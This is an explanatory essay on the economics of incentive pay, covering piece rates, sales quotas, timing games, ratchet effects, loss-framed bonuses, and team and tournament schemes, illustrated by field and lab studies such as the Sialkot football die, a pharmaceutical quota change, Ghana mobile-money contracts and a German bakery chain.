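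Other evidence suggests that quality suffers most where nobody can see it. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which an economics journal paid its referees to deliver reports on time. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. An earlier study in one of the Fujian factories examined tasks where managers could observe quality and found no loss of quality from a quantity bonus.

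In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) found a result even further from the standard prediction. Their workers produced better work on piece rates than on a flat wage. They suggest that workers who do not know how closely an employer checks may assume that only an employer able to spot bad work would pay by the piece, and so take the piece rate as a warning. The Fujian workers were regular employees who already knew how light the inspections were, so a bonus was unlikely to change their minds. If that accounts for the difference, a new piece rate could appear harmless at first, then lower quality as workers learn what the employer actually checks.

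### Workers who hide a better method

Honest advice is another unmeasured part of many jobs. Employers can see defects if they look, but they may never notice that honest advice is missing. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, came across this problem by accident in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes 30 million footballs a year.

The researchers had invented a die, a metal cutting tool, that cut more pentagons from each sheet of artificial leather. It reduced the total cost of a ball by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins averaged 8%. In May 2012 they gave it to 35 firms and expected it to spread quickly. Fifteen months later, only five of those firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

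Owners most often blamed resistance from their employees. More than 90% of firms paid pure piece rates, which gave cutters no reward for saving material. The new die slowed cutters down at least while they learned to use it, so at an unchanged rate they would earn less while the owner gained. Some cutters therefore told owners that the die was no good. One large firm that paid its workers a monthly salary plus a performance bonus bought 40 of the dies, although it had not been given one.

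In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 surviving firms into two groups and reminded all of them about the die. In 15 firms they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each, if they showed the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 with the offer had adopted it, and none of the 13 without the offer had.

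The sample is very small, although the result passes statistical tests designed for small samples. The offer also came with an explanation, which may explain part of the effect. Still, the median saving from the die was about $413 a month, enough to cover the two payments in under three weeks. Atkin and colleagues think that owners either had not thought of changing how they paid or found it too troublesome. In Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics*, Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, concludes that workers may need a share of the benefits before they report truthfully on a new technology.

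In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) model a harsher version of the cutters' problem, in which workers train an AI system that will take over their job. A worker can shirk, cooperate, or keep output up while obstructing the training, for instance by dealing with customers on channels the firm does not record. Measuring output would not reveal the obstruction.

Firms in the model discourage shirking by paying more than workers could get elsewhere, so that workers have something to lose if they are dismissed. Training an AI system weakens this threat, because a worker who cooperates with the training will lose the job anyway. The firm therefore has to make the job more attractive, which leaves the worker better off than if the AI system did not exist. The firm may also have to train the system slowly, because workers will obstruct the training if the system learns faster than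 the firm can detect the obstruction.

A bonus paid when the AI system is completed can remove both problems if it is at least as large as the advantage the worker got from the job before AI. The payments in Sialkot had the same purpose, but a cutter there could show the owner that the die worked. A worker can't show in the same way that their cooperation helped complete an AI system, and the firm saves money by denying that it did, so workers may not believe the promise of a bonus.

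No one has yet tested the model in the field, though Gans and Landry point to events at Meta. In April 2026 the company began recording employees' keystrokes and screens to train AI, while cutting about 10% of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and by June Meta had scaled it back.

### Remedies and their costs

An employer that cannot find a well-aligned measure can attach a financial reward or penalty to what its scheme neglects, as Safelite did with quality. Fung's *To Each According to His Work* reports that an installer who did a shoddy job had to fix it at his own expense, so the piece rate did not reward rushing. Safelite could apply this rule because bad work was easy to detect and trace to the installer.

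Deducting pay for faults would be harder where most faults go unnoticed. If inspectors find only one fault in 20, the deduction has to be 20 times the damage to discourage carelessness fully. For a fault that cost one of the Fujian factories a dollar, the deduction would have to be $20, or about two days' pay. Workers would also risk paying for faults they did not cause, such as a defective part, and would want higher wages in return.

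Adding measures is the more usual response. A help desk could pay for closed tickets and deduct pay for those that customers reopen. Each added measure costs money to collect, is affected by luck, and distorts behavior in its own way. Kerr's insurer measured complaints, speed and attendance, and the pressure for speed made the overpayment worse.

A supervisor can judge parts of a job that no count captures, but a court can hardly enforce a bonus that depends on somebody's opinion, and a firm may be tempted to withhold it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) show in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that better objective measures can sometimes help by making the continuing relationship with workers more valuable, so that the firm has more to lose by breaking its word.

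Observing the neglected part of the job may be enough, without tying pay to it. Hong and colleagues recommend this and suggest publishing the results. The employer still has to pay for inspections, and workers have to believe that somebody will act on the findings.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to split the job, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with a strong incentive, and another does the rest on a salary. The company in the sales example could pay one employee a high commission to find customers and another a salary to look after them. But customers would have to get used to a new person, who would know less about what they had been promised. Some tasks, such as fitting a windshield, cannot be split because the same person has to be both fast and careful.

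Employers can also forbid activities that distract from the job, such as private calls or selling another firm's products. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such rules suit jobs whose results are hard to measure, which may be why salaried bureaucrats face more of them than salespeople on commission. But a ban also stops the useful part of an activity. A short private call may be worth more than the minutes of work it replaces, but a firm that cannot limit the length of calls may be right to ban them all.

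A company can weaken the incentive without new data or reorganisation, but it loses some of the effort the scheme was meant to produce. In the sales example, paying no commission would be the right choice if a unit of effort on existing customers were worth $2,000. If it were worth only $1,000, the best rate would be a half, and paying either no commission or the full rate of 1 would lose about $167 a month compared with the best rate.

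## Choosing the size and shape of the payment

Few real sales schemes pay the same share of every new sale, as the one in the last example did. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1998 survey of Fortune 500 companies in which 95% used plans with a quota, a level of sales that people must reach before some or all of their variable pay begins. Two schemes with the same average cost can pay very different amounts for one more sale.

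### What the next sale pays

The table compares five pay schemes for a salesperson with a quarterly quota of $100,000. Each scheme pays $2,500 if she sells exactly that much. The table shows what she would earn under each scheme from her next $2,000 sale when she is far below the quota, just below it and just above it.

| Scheme | At $60,000 | At $98,000 | At $102,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate: 2.5% of all sales | $50 | $50 | $50 |
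| Commission above a floor: 8.33% of sales beyond $70,000 | $0 | $167 | $167 |
| The same commission, capped at $2,500 | $0 | $167 | $0 |
| Threshold bonus: $2,500 on reaching $100,000 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Flat payment: $2,500 whatever she sells | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When a salesperson is just below her quota, the threshold bonus is larger than the revenue from the sale she still needs, so she would come out ahead by buying the goods herself.

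Earlier in the quarter, she does not know where she will finish, so a threshold bonus rewards extra work only by raising her chance of reaching the quota. Suppose that, because of luck, her final sales are normally distributed around the total she expects, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If she expects to finish at $100,000, another $1,000 of sales raises her chance of a bonus by 4 percentage points, which is worth about $100 to her. If she expects to finish at $80,000, another $1,000 is worth about $15. The constant rate would pay $25 in both cases.

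With a standard deviation of $20,000, the two figures for the threshold bonus become $50 and $31. A threshold therefore concentrates the incentive on people who expect to finish near it, especially when results are easy to predict. An employer that sets one quota for a team of very uneven ability will pay for effort from the few people in the middle.

### A drug company drops its bonus

The 8.33% commission in the table comes from a pharmaceutical company in an emerging economy. Kishore and colleagues persuaded the company to replace a threshold bonus, worth about 2.5% of the quota, with an 8.33% commission on sales above 70% of the old quota. Anyone who sold exactly the old quota earned the same under both plans. The change took effect in all 458 sales territories in October 2008.

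Only 14% of salespeople reached their quota in a typical quarter under the bonus, while 60% reached the new, lower quota under the commission. Kishore and colleagues estimate that sales per person rose by about 24%, with the largest gains in the least productive territories. This is consistent with the table, since salespeople in those territories had been too far from the old quota for it to matter to them.

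The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, because every territory switched at once and left no comparison group. Average sales per person rose by 10% before statistical adjustment, and the adjusted estimates run from 22% to more than 50%, depending on how the regression handles the season and the lowered quotas. Even on the unadjusted figures, incentive pay rose by only about 8 cents for each extra dollar of sales, so the new plan would have paid for itself if the company's margin on those sales was above 8%.

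The bonus did have one advantage, because a threshold that most people can reach leaves them time for the parts of the job that go unmeasured. Salespeople visited pharmacies, which could order on the spot, and doctors, whose goodwill mattered to the company but rarely led to a sale that quarter. Under the bonus plan, salespeople who had reached their quota had nothing more to gain from selling, and their doctor visits rose from about 8 a day to 13. Under the commission, those who had passed the quota kept seeking orders, and their doctor visits fell from 8.5 a day to 6.9.

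### Five contracts in Ghana

A nationwide experiment in Ghana compared different shapes of payment at the same time, and also tested whether managers could tell which would work. MTN MobileMoney, the country's largest mobile-money company, relies on agents who take deposits and hand out cash, much as bank tellers do, and who choose their own hours. Annan and Raymond (2026), in *Beliefs Over Contracts*, gave these agents one of five contracts:

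- a linear commission, which paid a bonus for every unit of output and was the company's existing system;
- a threshold bonus;
- a franchise contract, in which the agent paid a fee up front and received a higher commission;
- a tournament, with an extra bonus for the top performers in each locality;
- a flat weekly bonus that did not depend on output.

The researchers set the amounts so that all five contracts had the same expected cost to the company. Before the trial began, 456 managers ranked the contracts by the profit they expected from each. To encourage careful answers, the researchers promised to use the higher-ranked contracts in more places. According to the trial's registration, Annan and Raymond's *Perceptions and Performance Under Incentive Contracts* (2024), the managers' favourite was to go to 25% of communities and their least favourite to 15%. A computer chose the communities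 at random, and all the agents in a community worked under the same contract. The company's records covered about 2,300 agents in 473 communities from May to July 2025.

The tournament raised revenue by more than 20% over the linear commission, and the gain lasted all three months of the trial. The threshold and flat bonuses both reduced revenue substantially. Annan and Raymond attribute the differences to how much agents worked, rather than to which agents took part or what they charged. Because all agents in a community had the same contract, the tournament's gain can't have come only from agents taking customers from local competitors, although they may have taken some from nearby communities. The trial doesn't show how agents who keep losing would respond over several years, or how ranking affects cooperation.

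Managers correctly expected the flat bonus to do badly. But most of them ranked the threshold bonus, which reduced revenue, above the tournament, which raised it most.

An October 2026 revision of the paper emphasises profit instead of revenue, and a different contract performs best on that measure. *Managers misjudged incentive contracts in mobile-money experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the franchise contract produced the highest company profit after payments to agents, although managers had ranked it fourth of the five. It raised revenue only modestly, and the company benefited largely because of how the contract divided the money, with lower returns for agents. The profit comparison also depends on modelled terms, including the recovery of debts from agents who leave.

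The two findings are compatible, because a contract can bring in the most revenue without leaving the company the largest share. An agent who has paid a fee also bears the loss in a bad week. Once Annan and Raymond allowed for risk, other contracts were better for the agents. A company that adopted the franchise contract because of the profit figures might later find it harder to recruit agents.

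### Moving results from one period to another

Because a quota has a deadline, salespeople can raise their pay by changing when they record orders, without bringing the company any additional sales. Someone just short of the quota gains by bringing next quarter's orders forward. Someone who has already passed it, or has no hope of reaching it, gains by holding orders back to count toward the next quota.

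In *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (1995, revised 1998), Oyer found signs of this across American manufacturing. After allowing for ordinary seasonal variation, companies sold more at the end of their financial year, and less at the start, than in the middle. Computer makers' sales rose by 5.3% at the end of the year and then fell by 6.4%. Prices in many industries were also lower near the end of the year, but not by enough to explain the whole pattern.

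Oyer could not see the salespeople's contracts, and sales may rise before a deadline because people are working harder. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) uses the contracts and monthly sales of 2,570 salespeople at a Fortune 500 maker of office equipment, who earned bonuses for meeting quarterly and annual quotas. In an analysis of each sales force's average sales, revenue was about 77% above its usual level in the last month of the year and 31% below it in the month after. The fall cancelled 41% of the rise, and sales did not clearly fall after the quarterly deadlines. Steenburgh concludes that the bonuses mainly made people work harder.

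He also shows how easily an analyst could reach the opposite conclusion. When he left the quarterly bonuses out of the calculation, the fall after the year's end appeared larger than the rise before it, because the quarterly peaks had made an ordinary month look busier than it was.

How far salespeople can shift the timing of a sale depends on what they sell. An order for office equipment may need long negotiations, bank credit and the approval of managers on both sides. The pharmaceutical salespeople took many small orders from shopkeepers they knew well, and could offer them easier credit. Under the old bonus, territories that had passed their quota before the last month of the quarter sold about 34% less in that month and 36% more in the next. Territories far below the quota showed the same pattern, but with smaller swings. These swings almost disappeared after the company changed to the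 commission.

### Paying for a deal at the wrong time

Commissions can cause the same trouble if the rate rises with sales. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019) describes a typical software company's plan, in which the rate climbs from 2% for someone who sells $100,000 in a quarter to 25% for someone who sells $8 million. A salesperson then earns much more by closing four deals in one quarter than by closing one in each of four quarters.

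A simpler plan might pay 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything beyond. Suppose a salesperson has just reached $1 million, and one of her customers is ready to spend $500,000 early in the next quarter. If the customer waits, she earns 5% of $500,000, or $25,000. If she offers a 20% discount to close the deal now, she earns 15% of $400,000, or $60,000. She would earn more by closing now at any discount of less than two-thirds. With the 20% discount, her company gives up $100,000 of revenue and pays $35,000 more in commission for a sale it would have made anyway.

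Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading seller of business software agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their own commission. The mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. Kwak (2014), who worked in the industry, reports in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal size of about $350,000 and an average discount of more than 30%.

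Managers also press for discounts at the end of every quarter to meet their own figures. That pressure alone does not explain Larkin's result, because he compared each deal's price with what the timing was worth to the salesperson who closed it.

The company may still have been right to keep the plan. Larkin's estimate covers the cost of mistimed deals but not the value of any extra effort, which might be greater. Kwak reports Larkin's suggestion that such plans appeal to overconfident salespeople, who work hard for top rates they will probably never earn. Kwak himself guesses that an experienced sales force would see any new plan as a pay cut, and that the resulting quarrels and departures would cost more than the discounts.

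### Targets for managers and executives

Senior staff have more ways to reach a target than salespeople do, because they can change budgets, accounts and other people's quotas. *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2017) examined the goals in American executives' incentive contracts and found that many more companies narrowly beat a goal than just missed it. If results reflected only effort and luck, the two groups should be about equal in size.

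This bunching was strongest for earnings goals and where pay depended on a single goal. Companies that just beat a goal for earnings per share spent less on research and development than other companies and had more unusual accruals (accounting adjustments that move income between periods). Those that just beat a profit goal spent less on selling and administration. Some of these cuts may have been sensible, and an executive who sees a target within reach may work harder. But a company that cuts research to reach this year's target could lose more than the bonus is worth.

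Middle managers can adjust their salespeople's quotas. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior* (Benson, 2013) uses records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quota. These managers have a personal reason to keep weak salespeople, because an empty post sells nothing, and to make those salespeople's quotas easier. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13–15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

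With a constant commission rate, salespeople gain little by moving a sale from one period to another, because it pays the same in either. An employer that needs a quota can start paying commission well below it, as the drug company did, or require approval for large discounts. Longer periods mean fewer deadlines, but people who fall behind early then spend more time without an incentive.

### When good results bring harder targets

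Even a constant rate will fail if workers expect the employer to cut it. A machinist who makes 10 parts a day at $20 each earns $200. She finds a faster way to work, makes 12 and earns $240. If the company then decides the job has become too easy and lowers the rate to $16.67, she earns $200 again but has to make 12 parts instead of 10. Workers who expect such a cut limit their output, which economists call the ratchet effect.

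The sociologist Donald Roy saw workers limit their output while he was a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945, as he described in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop paid piece rates with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. On well-paid jobs, the operators stopped at about $1.25 an hour because they were sure that higher earnings would bring a cut in the rate. Experienced men warned Roy when he seemed likely to exceed that limit. Some reached the day's limit hours early and spent the rest of the shift idle.

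Workers slowed down on badly paid jobs, where they could not hope to beat the guarantee and would receive 85 cents however many pieces they made. Roy's own hours fell into two clusters, one near the ceiling and one below the guarantee. For much of the time, workers on piece rates therefore earned nothing extra by making another piece.

Roy's account of one shop can't show how common this is, and workers may restrict output for other reasons, such as protecting slower colleagues. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested the mechanism in a laboratory, where some participants played firms that could raise their demands after seeing the first round's output. Able workers held back, as Roy's colleagues had. The effect nearly disappeared when firms had to compete for workers or workers had to compete for jobs.

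Bouwens and Kroos (2011) found something similar outside the laboratory in *Target Ratcheting and Effort Reduction*. Store managers at a retail chain who had sold well for three quarters eased off in the fourth, and those who did received lower targets for the following year. Sales can also drop after a strong start because good luck runs out, but the easier targets gave these managers a reason to slow down.

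To prevent the ratchet effect, an employer has to promise not to lower a rate or raise a target because workers have done well. It can keep the right to change the rate when it buys a new machine or redesigns the product, if it says so beforehand. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment known for its piece rates, has long followed such a rule. The promise should also cover improvements that workers find themselves. Otherwise, they will have the same reason that the football cutters in Sialkot had to hide a better method.

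An employer that promises not to cut the rate has to go on paying it even if it was set too high by mistake, which can be expensive. The employer is also most tempted to break the promise when workers have responded most. A trial period with an announced end helps, and so does basing new targets on the results of a whole region or industry, which no single worker can do much to change.

### How large the payment should be

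In the basic model, people always work harder when they receive a larger share. But the supermarket managers in Germany did not respond even when their rate tripled, and a bigger bonus does not help when people cannot influence the measure it is based on. Payments can also be too small to motivate anyone.

Very large payments may make performance worse. For *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues asked 87 people in rural India to play six games that tested memory, creativity and motor skill. The top prize was about a day's pay for one group, two weeks' pay for another and five months' pay for a third. The second group did no better than the first, and the third did worst.

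A second experiment, with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a task that required thinking with one that required only effort. The students could earn up to $30 or up to $300 for a few minutes' work. With more money at stake, they were faster at pressing two keys in turn but worse at finding numbers that added up to ten. The researchers suggest that high stakes make people anxious and draw their attention to the reward, and that this does little harm to their performance on a mechanical task.

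These experiments used small samples, and the participants played an unfamiliar game for only minutes while someone watched. A surgeon or a trader has practised under pressure for years, and an annual bonus depends on thousands of decisions, most of them made when the money seems far away. The experiments are a better guide to a single presentation that decides a year's pay than to a high salary with a large bonus.

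A later and much larger study, *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023), did not find the same harm. It gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that commonly lead people into errors of reasoning, and offered some of them more than a month's income for a correct answer. Those students spent 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved slightly or not at all. The tasks differed from the Indian games, so this was not a direct replication. An employer offering the same bonus would have got more effort but almost no improvement in the work, because the students did not know how to do better.

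The size of an incentive affects who applies as well as how people work. Kellogg Insight's *How Higher Pay Incentives Can Backfire* disputes that ever steeper incentives always attract better staff, a lesson companies took from Safelite. Safelite moved from no incentive to a moderate one, with a guaranteed wage as a floor. A company that doubles an already high commission may mostly attract people who enjoy risk or overrate themselves.

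### Bonuses that people can lose

Some employers have tried to get more work for the same bonus by presenting it as money that workers already have and may lose. People generally dislike losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, so the threat of a loss should make them work harder.

Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, compared two ways of wording a bonus at a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Some workers received a letter promising a bonus for each week in which they met a production target. Others were told that the bonus was provisionally theirs, but that they would lose part of it for each week in which they missed the target. Both letters raised output. Among teams, the loss wording raised it by about 1% more than the ordinary wording, and the difference lasted for the whole experiment. That gain is worth having, since it only requires rewording a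 letter, but it is small compared with the effect of the bonus itself.

Most employers may gain little from framing a bonus as a loss. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) pooled the available studies and found that this framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but by only 0.02 in the field. In a workplace where output has a standard deviation of 15% of its average, 0.02 is a gain of 0.3%. Ferraro and Tracy also found signs of publication bias in the laboratory studies, and their own, more careful experiment gave an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Most participants preferred the ordinary bonus, and output rose detectably only among the fifth or so who preferred the loss-framed one.

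Paying bonuses in advance and taking them back if targets are missed can reduce performance. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* reports an experiment at 294 car dealerships, some of which received their sales bonuses before the sales period and had to return them if they missed their targets. The others had the same targets and were paid the same sums afterwards. Prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 5%, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months.

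According to Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024), the fall came from the group of car models with the smaller of two bonuses. Pierce attributes the result to gaming. Dealers who feared losing the larger bonus may have concentrated on the cars that counted towards it and neglected the rest. The Chinese factory workers had a single output target, so they had less opportunity to do this.

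## Choosing between individual, team, ranked and discretionary pay

Commissions and quota bonuses usually depend on one person's results. An employer can also pay a team for what its members produce together, pay people for finishing ahead of their colleagues, or let a manager decide who deserves a bonus. The choice affects how people treat each other as well as how hard they work, because it determines whether colleagues gain or lose when somebody does well.

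### Individual pay

Individual pay produced the large gains among windshield installers and tree planters, who worked separately, but it makes workers lose money when they stop to help a colleague. Suppose two technicians each earn $20 a repair and can do one an hour, but one is stuck on an unfamiliar machine. An hour of the other's help would save him two hours, enough for two more repairs. The firm would gain one repair overall, but the helper would lose $20 while her colleague earned $40 more. They could agree to split the money, but a firm can't count on that.

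### Team pay

A team bonus encourages people to help each other, but it weakens each person's own incentive to work. If N members share a bonus equally, each keeps only 1/N of what their own extra effort adds to it. This creates a temptation to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding.

In the basic model, a salesperson who earns a commission of half the extra profit she generates brings in another $1,000 a month. The table shows what happens if she joins a team of similar people who split the same commission equally.

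| Team size | What she keeps of an extra $100 | Extra profit per person | Extra profit for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $25 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $10 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $5 | $100 | $1,000 |

Ten people who share the commission bring in no more than one person who keeps all of it. The employer could restore the incentive by paying each member 50 cents for every dollar the team adds. But a team of ten would then cost the employer $5 for each extra dollar of profit, so the employer would gain $4 whenever the team brought in a dollar less.

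### A bonus for bakery shops

Some managers at a German bakery chain expected free-riding when economists proposed a bonus for shop teams. *Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the bonus in the chain's 193 shops, which had 1,300 employees. From April to June 2014, about half the shops, chosen at random, could earn €100 a month for reaching their sales target, plus €50 for each percentage point above it, up to a total of €300. Staff split the money according to their hours. In an average shop, selling 1% more meant about €270 of extra sales and brought each of the five or so eligible employees roughly €10.

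Sales rose by about 3%. In the working-paper version, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2015) estimate that this brought in about €134,000 of extra operating profit over the three months. The team bonuses cost €35,000. Supervisors and managers already had bonuses that depended on sales, and these rose by €28,000. Setting up the scheme cost another €25,000, which left the company about €46,000 ahead.

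The 1/N calculation assumes that one person's effort adds the same amount whatever the others do, which was not true in these shops. At busy times, one assistant could take the money while another handed over the bread, and the queue moved only as fast as the slower of the two. In the extreme case, where five people all depend on each other's pace, someone who does €1 less work slows everyone down and costs the team €5. Her one-fifth share of that loss is €1, the same as if she worked alone. But speeding up alone achieves nothing, so such a team can also get stuck at a slow pace.

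The sales records fit this explanation. The number of customers rose nearly as much as sales, while spending per customer hardly changed, so the staff seem to have served people faster rather than persuaded them to buy more. Sales rose 5.5% in large towns, where long queues were more likely to drive customers away, and not at all in villages.

The bonus also failed where many of the staff could not receive it. The company excluded "mini-jobbers", about 30% of employees, because they earned up to €450 a month tax-free and would have lost that exemption if a bonus had taken them over the limit. Friebel reports in Goethe University Frankfurt's *Promoting Team Spirit with Bonus Payments* that the bonus had no effect in shops where mini-jobbers did more than 20% of the work. Their colleagues could have offered them part of the bonus to work faster, but apparently nobody did. This is evidence against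 the common view that team pay works because members put pressure on each other, although shops with many mini-jobbers may have differed in other ways.

Larger shops responded at least as strongly as smaller ones. Friebel attributes this to their busier locations, although the working paper found that town size did not explain the pattern. He doubts that a bonus shared by thousands of employees would motivate anyone, because each person's contribution is too small.

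The bakery's results should apply best to other places where people work side by side and can speed each other up, such as restaurants and warehouses. Teachers mostly work alone in their classrooms, which may be one reason group bonuses for them have a mixed record. Staff also have to understand the scheme. According to the American Economic Association's *Ensuring that everybody wins* (2017), the bakery explained to them that raising sales by 1% meant selling an extra ten rolls, two loaves, two sandwiches and four cups of coffee a day.

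### Ranked pay

A tournament removes the problem of sharing because the winner keeps the prize. The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that it can motivate as much effort as a piece rate. The employer only needs to know who produced more, not exactly how much each person produced. Luck that affects everyone, such as bad weather or a recession, does not change the ranking.

Suppose two equally good salespeople compete for a monthly prize, and personal luck makes each one's monthly profit vary with a standard deviation of $2,000. If luck is normally distributed, the gap between their profits has a standard deviation of about $2,800, and another $100 of profit raises a salesperson's chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points. With a prize of $3,545, the higher chance is worth $50 on average, which is what a 50% commission would pay on the same $100.

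The prize is itself a gamble, however. The table compares how much monthly pay varies under the two schemes, measured by its standard deviation.

| | Personal luck only | With shared luck of $4,000 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Commission of 50% | $1,000 | $2,236 |
| Prize of $3,545 | $1,772 | $1,772 |

Ranked pay protects staff from luck only when much of that luck affects them all. If luck is purely personal, ranking staff makes their pay riskier without increasing effort.

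Tournaments also work badly between people of unequal ability. If one of these salespeople expects to finish $4,000 ahead, another $100 of profit is worth only $18 to either of them, because it is unlikely to change who wins. The stronger one can therefore relax, and the weaker one may give up.

Contestants can also improve their chances by harming a rival. Taking $100 off the other person's results helps as much as adding $100 to one's own, and may be easier. Engel and Simon compared four levels of competition in an experiment and found that more intense competition increased both effort and the tendency to sabotage the other side. Contestants may also collude. If both salespeople reduce their effort by the same amount, each still wins half the time, and the employer pays the same prize for less work.

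### Fruit pickers who spared one another

Workers at a British fruit farm held back in this way when their pay depended on how their output compared with the average in the field that day. Anyone who picked faster reduced what the others earned. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, used the farm's records to compare this relative scheme with an ordinary piece rate.

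Suppose forty pickers each pick 10 kilos an hour, and each earns an hourly wage of £5 multiplied by her own output and divided by the average. If one of them picks 14 kilos instead, the average rises to 10.1 and she earns £6.93. The other 39 now earn £4.95 each. Her gain of £1.93 comes entirely out of their pay, and the farm gets 4 more kilos without paying more in wages.

After the farm switched from relative pay to a piece rate, the average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher. Under relative pay, people had held back most when they worked alongside friends. They did so only where they could see each other, which suggests that they were keeping to a shared understanding rather than being kind. The farm switched everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. The 50% figure also reflects how badly the old scheme worked as much as how well piece rates do.

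A later experiment on the same farm separated the effect of being ranked from the effect of a prize. In the 2005 season, pickers worked in teams of five that shared a piece rate, and they could choose new teammates every week. They each picked their own row, so unlike the bakery staff, they did not depend on each other's pace. Halfway through the season, the farm began posting every team's daily output. Later it added a weekly prize for the most productive team.

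*Team Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2012) found that posting team rankings reduced average productivity by 14%. Adding a prize then raised it by 24%, to about 7% above its starting level. The initial drop came only from the weaker teams, and the later gain only from the stronger ones.

Much of this came from people changing teams. The rankings led good pickers to leave their friends and join equally fast pickers. Friends had been less likely to free-ride on each other, and the farm lost that benefit when they separated. The slowest pickers were left with teammates who were neither fast nor friends. Teams that kept the same members did not slow down when the farm posted rankings, and their productivity rose by about 25% when it offered the prize. But these teams had chosen to stay together, so they may not have been typical. The three stages also ran one after another, so part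 of the difference between them may reflect changes over the season.

### Losing, quitting and dismissal

People who expect to lose may stop working. *Rethinking worker motivation* (Asri and Asri, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 2,400 online workers in the United States and India transcribed handwritten Latin in three-minute rounds and could quit at any time. All earned a piece rate for correct words. One group could also win a bonus for the best performance among five people, and it produced less in total than the group paid only the piece rate. The top performers worked harder, but many others quit early when they failed to win.

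The full results are in *Motivating Performance and Endurance*, a 2025 working paper by Asri, Asri and three colleagues. Two of those colleagues registered the plan before the experiment began, in Bjorvatn and Hofman (2021), *Motivating performance and endurance*. The plan assigned 600 people to each group and listed total production as an outcome, so the researchers did not pick that measure after seeing the results. But online workers lose little by leaving, while an employee who loses a monthly contest is more likely to stay and do less.

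Some companies have gone further and dismissed the people who finish last. At General Electric in the 1980s, managers sorted staff into the top 20%, the middle 70% and the bottom 10%, and dismissed the bottom group. *The hidden cost of firing your lowest performers* (Miller, 2026) reports a laboratory test of such schemes by Cardella, Kugler and Mao, published in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*. In the first of their two experiments, 194 students spent five minutes typing book numbers. All the groups in the main comparison competed for the same bonus, but in one the bottom half also had to leave the study. That group completed about 21.5% more entries, with no loss of accuracy.

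The remaining students then played games for money. Those who had survived the ranking shared less with a partner, contributed less to a common pot, trusted less and took more from others than equally high performers who had faced no threat of removal. In a third group, the researchers removed half the students at random. Those who remained behaved more like the students who had faced no threat, which suggests that competing to stay harmed cooperation more than seeing others leave did.

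Dismissing half the group is much harsher than dismissing a tenth, and these students had no working relationships to protect and no time to repair any damage. Still, a company that depends on cooperation should weigh this possible harm against the extra output. The harm may not appear in its sales figures for some time.

### Why some tournaments succeed

The mobile-money tournament in Ghana raised revenue, so discouragement and sabotage do not always outweigh the incentive. Studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) found that a tournament prize increased working time and effort by more than 80% compared with no explicit incentive. But a piece rate had a similar effect on effort, so an employer could have achieved a similar increase without a contest.

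That can't explain Ghana, where the alternative was a commission. The difference may be that mobile-money agents serve their own customers at their own stalls, so they have fewer chances to help, hinder or watch each other than pickers in the same field. The company also offered prizes to several top performers in each locality, whereas the online contest had one winner in five. And agents who already earned their living from the business had more reason to keep going after a loss than people transcribing Latin for a few minutes. These explanations came after the results, and no single experiment here tested them against each other.

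They do suggest ways to limit the damage. An employer can group people of similar ability, offer several prizes instead of one, and keep the ordinary commission so that losers still earn something for each sale. It should avoid ranking people who need each other's help. Teams can compete with other teams, as on the fruit farm, but an employer that lets people choose their teammates should expect the best workers to team up with each other.

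### Discretionary pay

With discretionary pay, a manager can reward work that no formula would count, such as two days an analyst spent fixing somebody else's mistake. The manager can also allow for bad luck and for tricks nobody foresaw. At Kerr's insurance company, a supervisor who read some of the files could have refused a bonus to anyone who overpaid claims.

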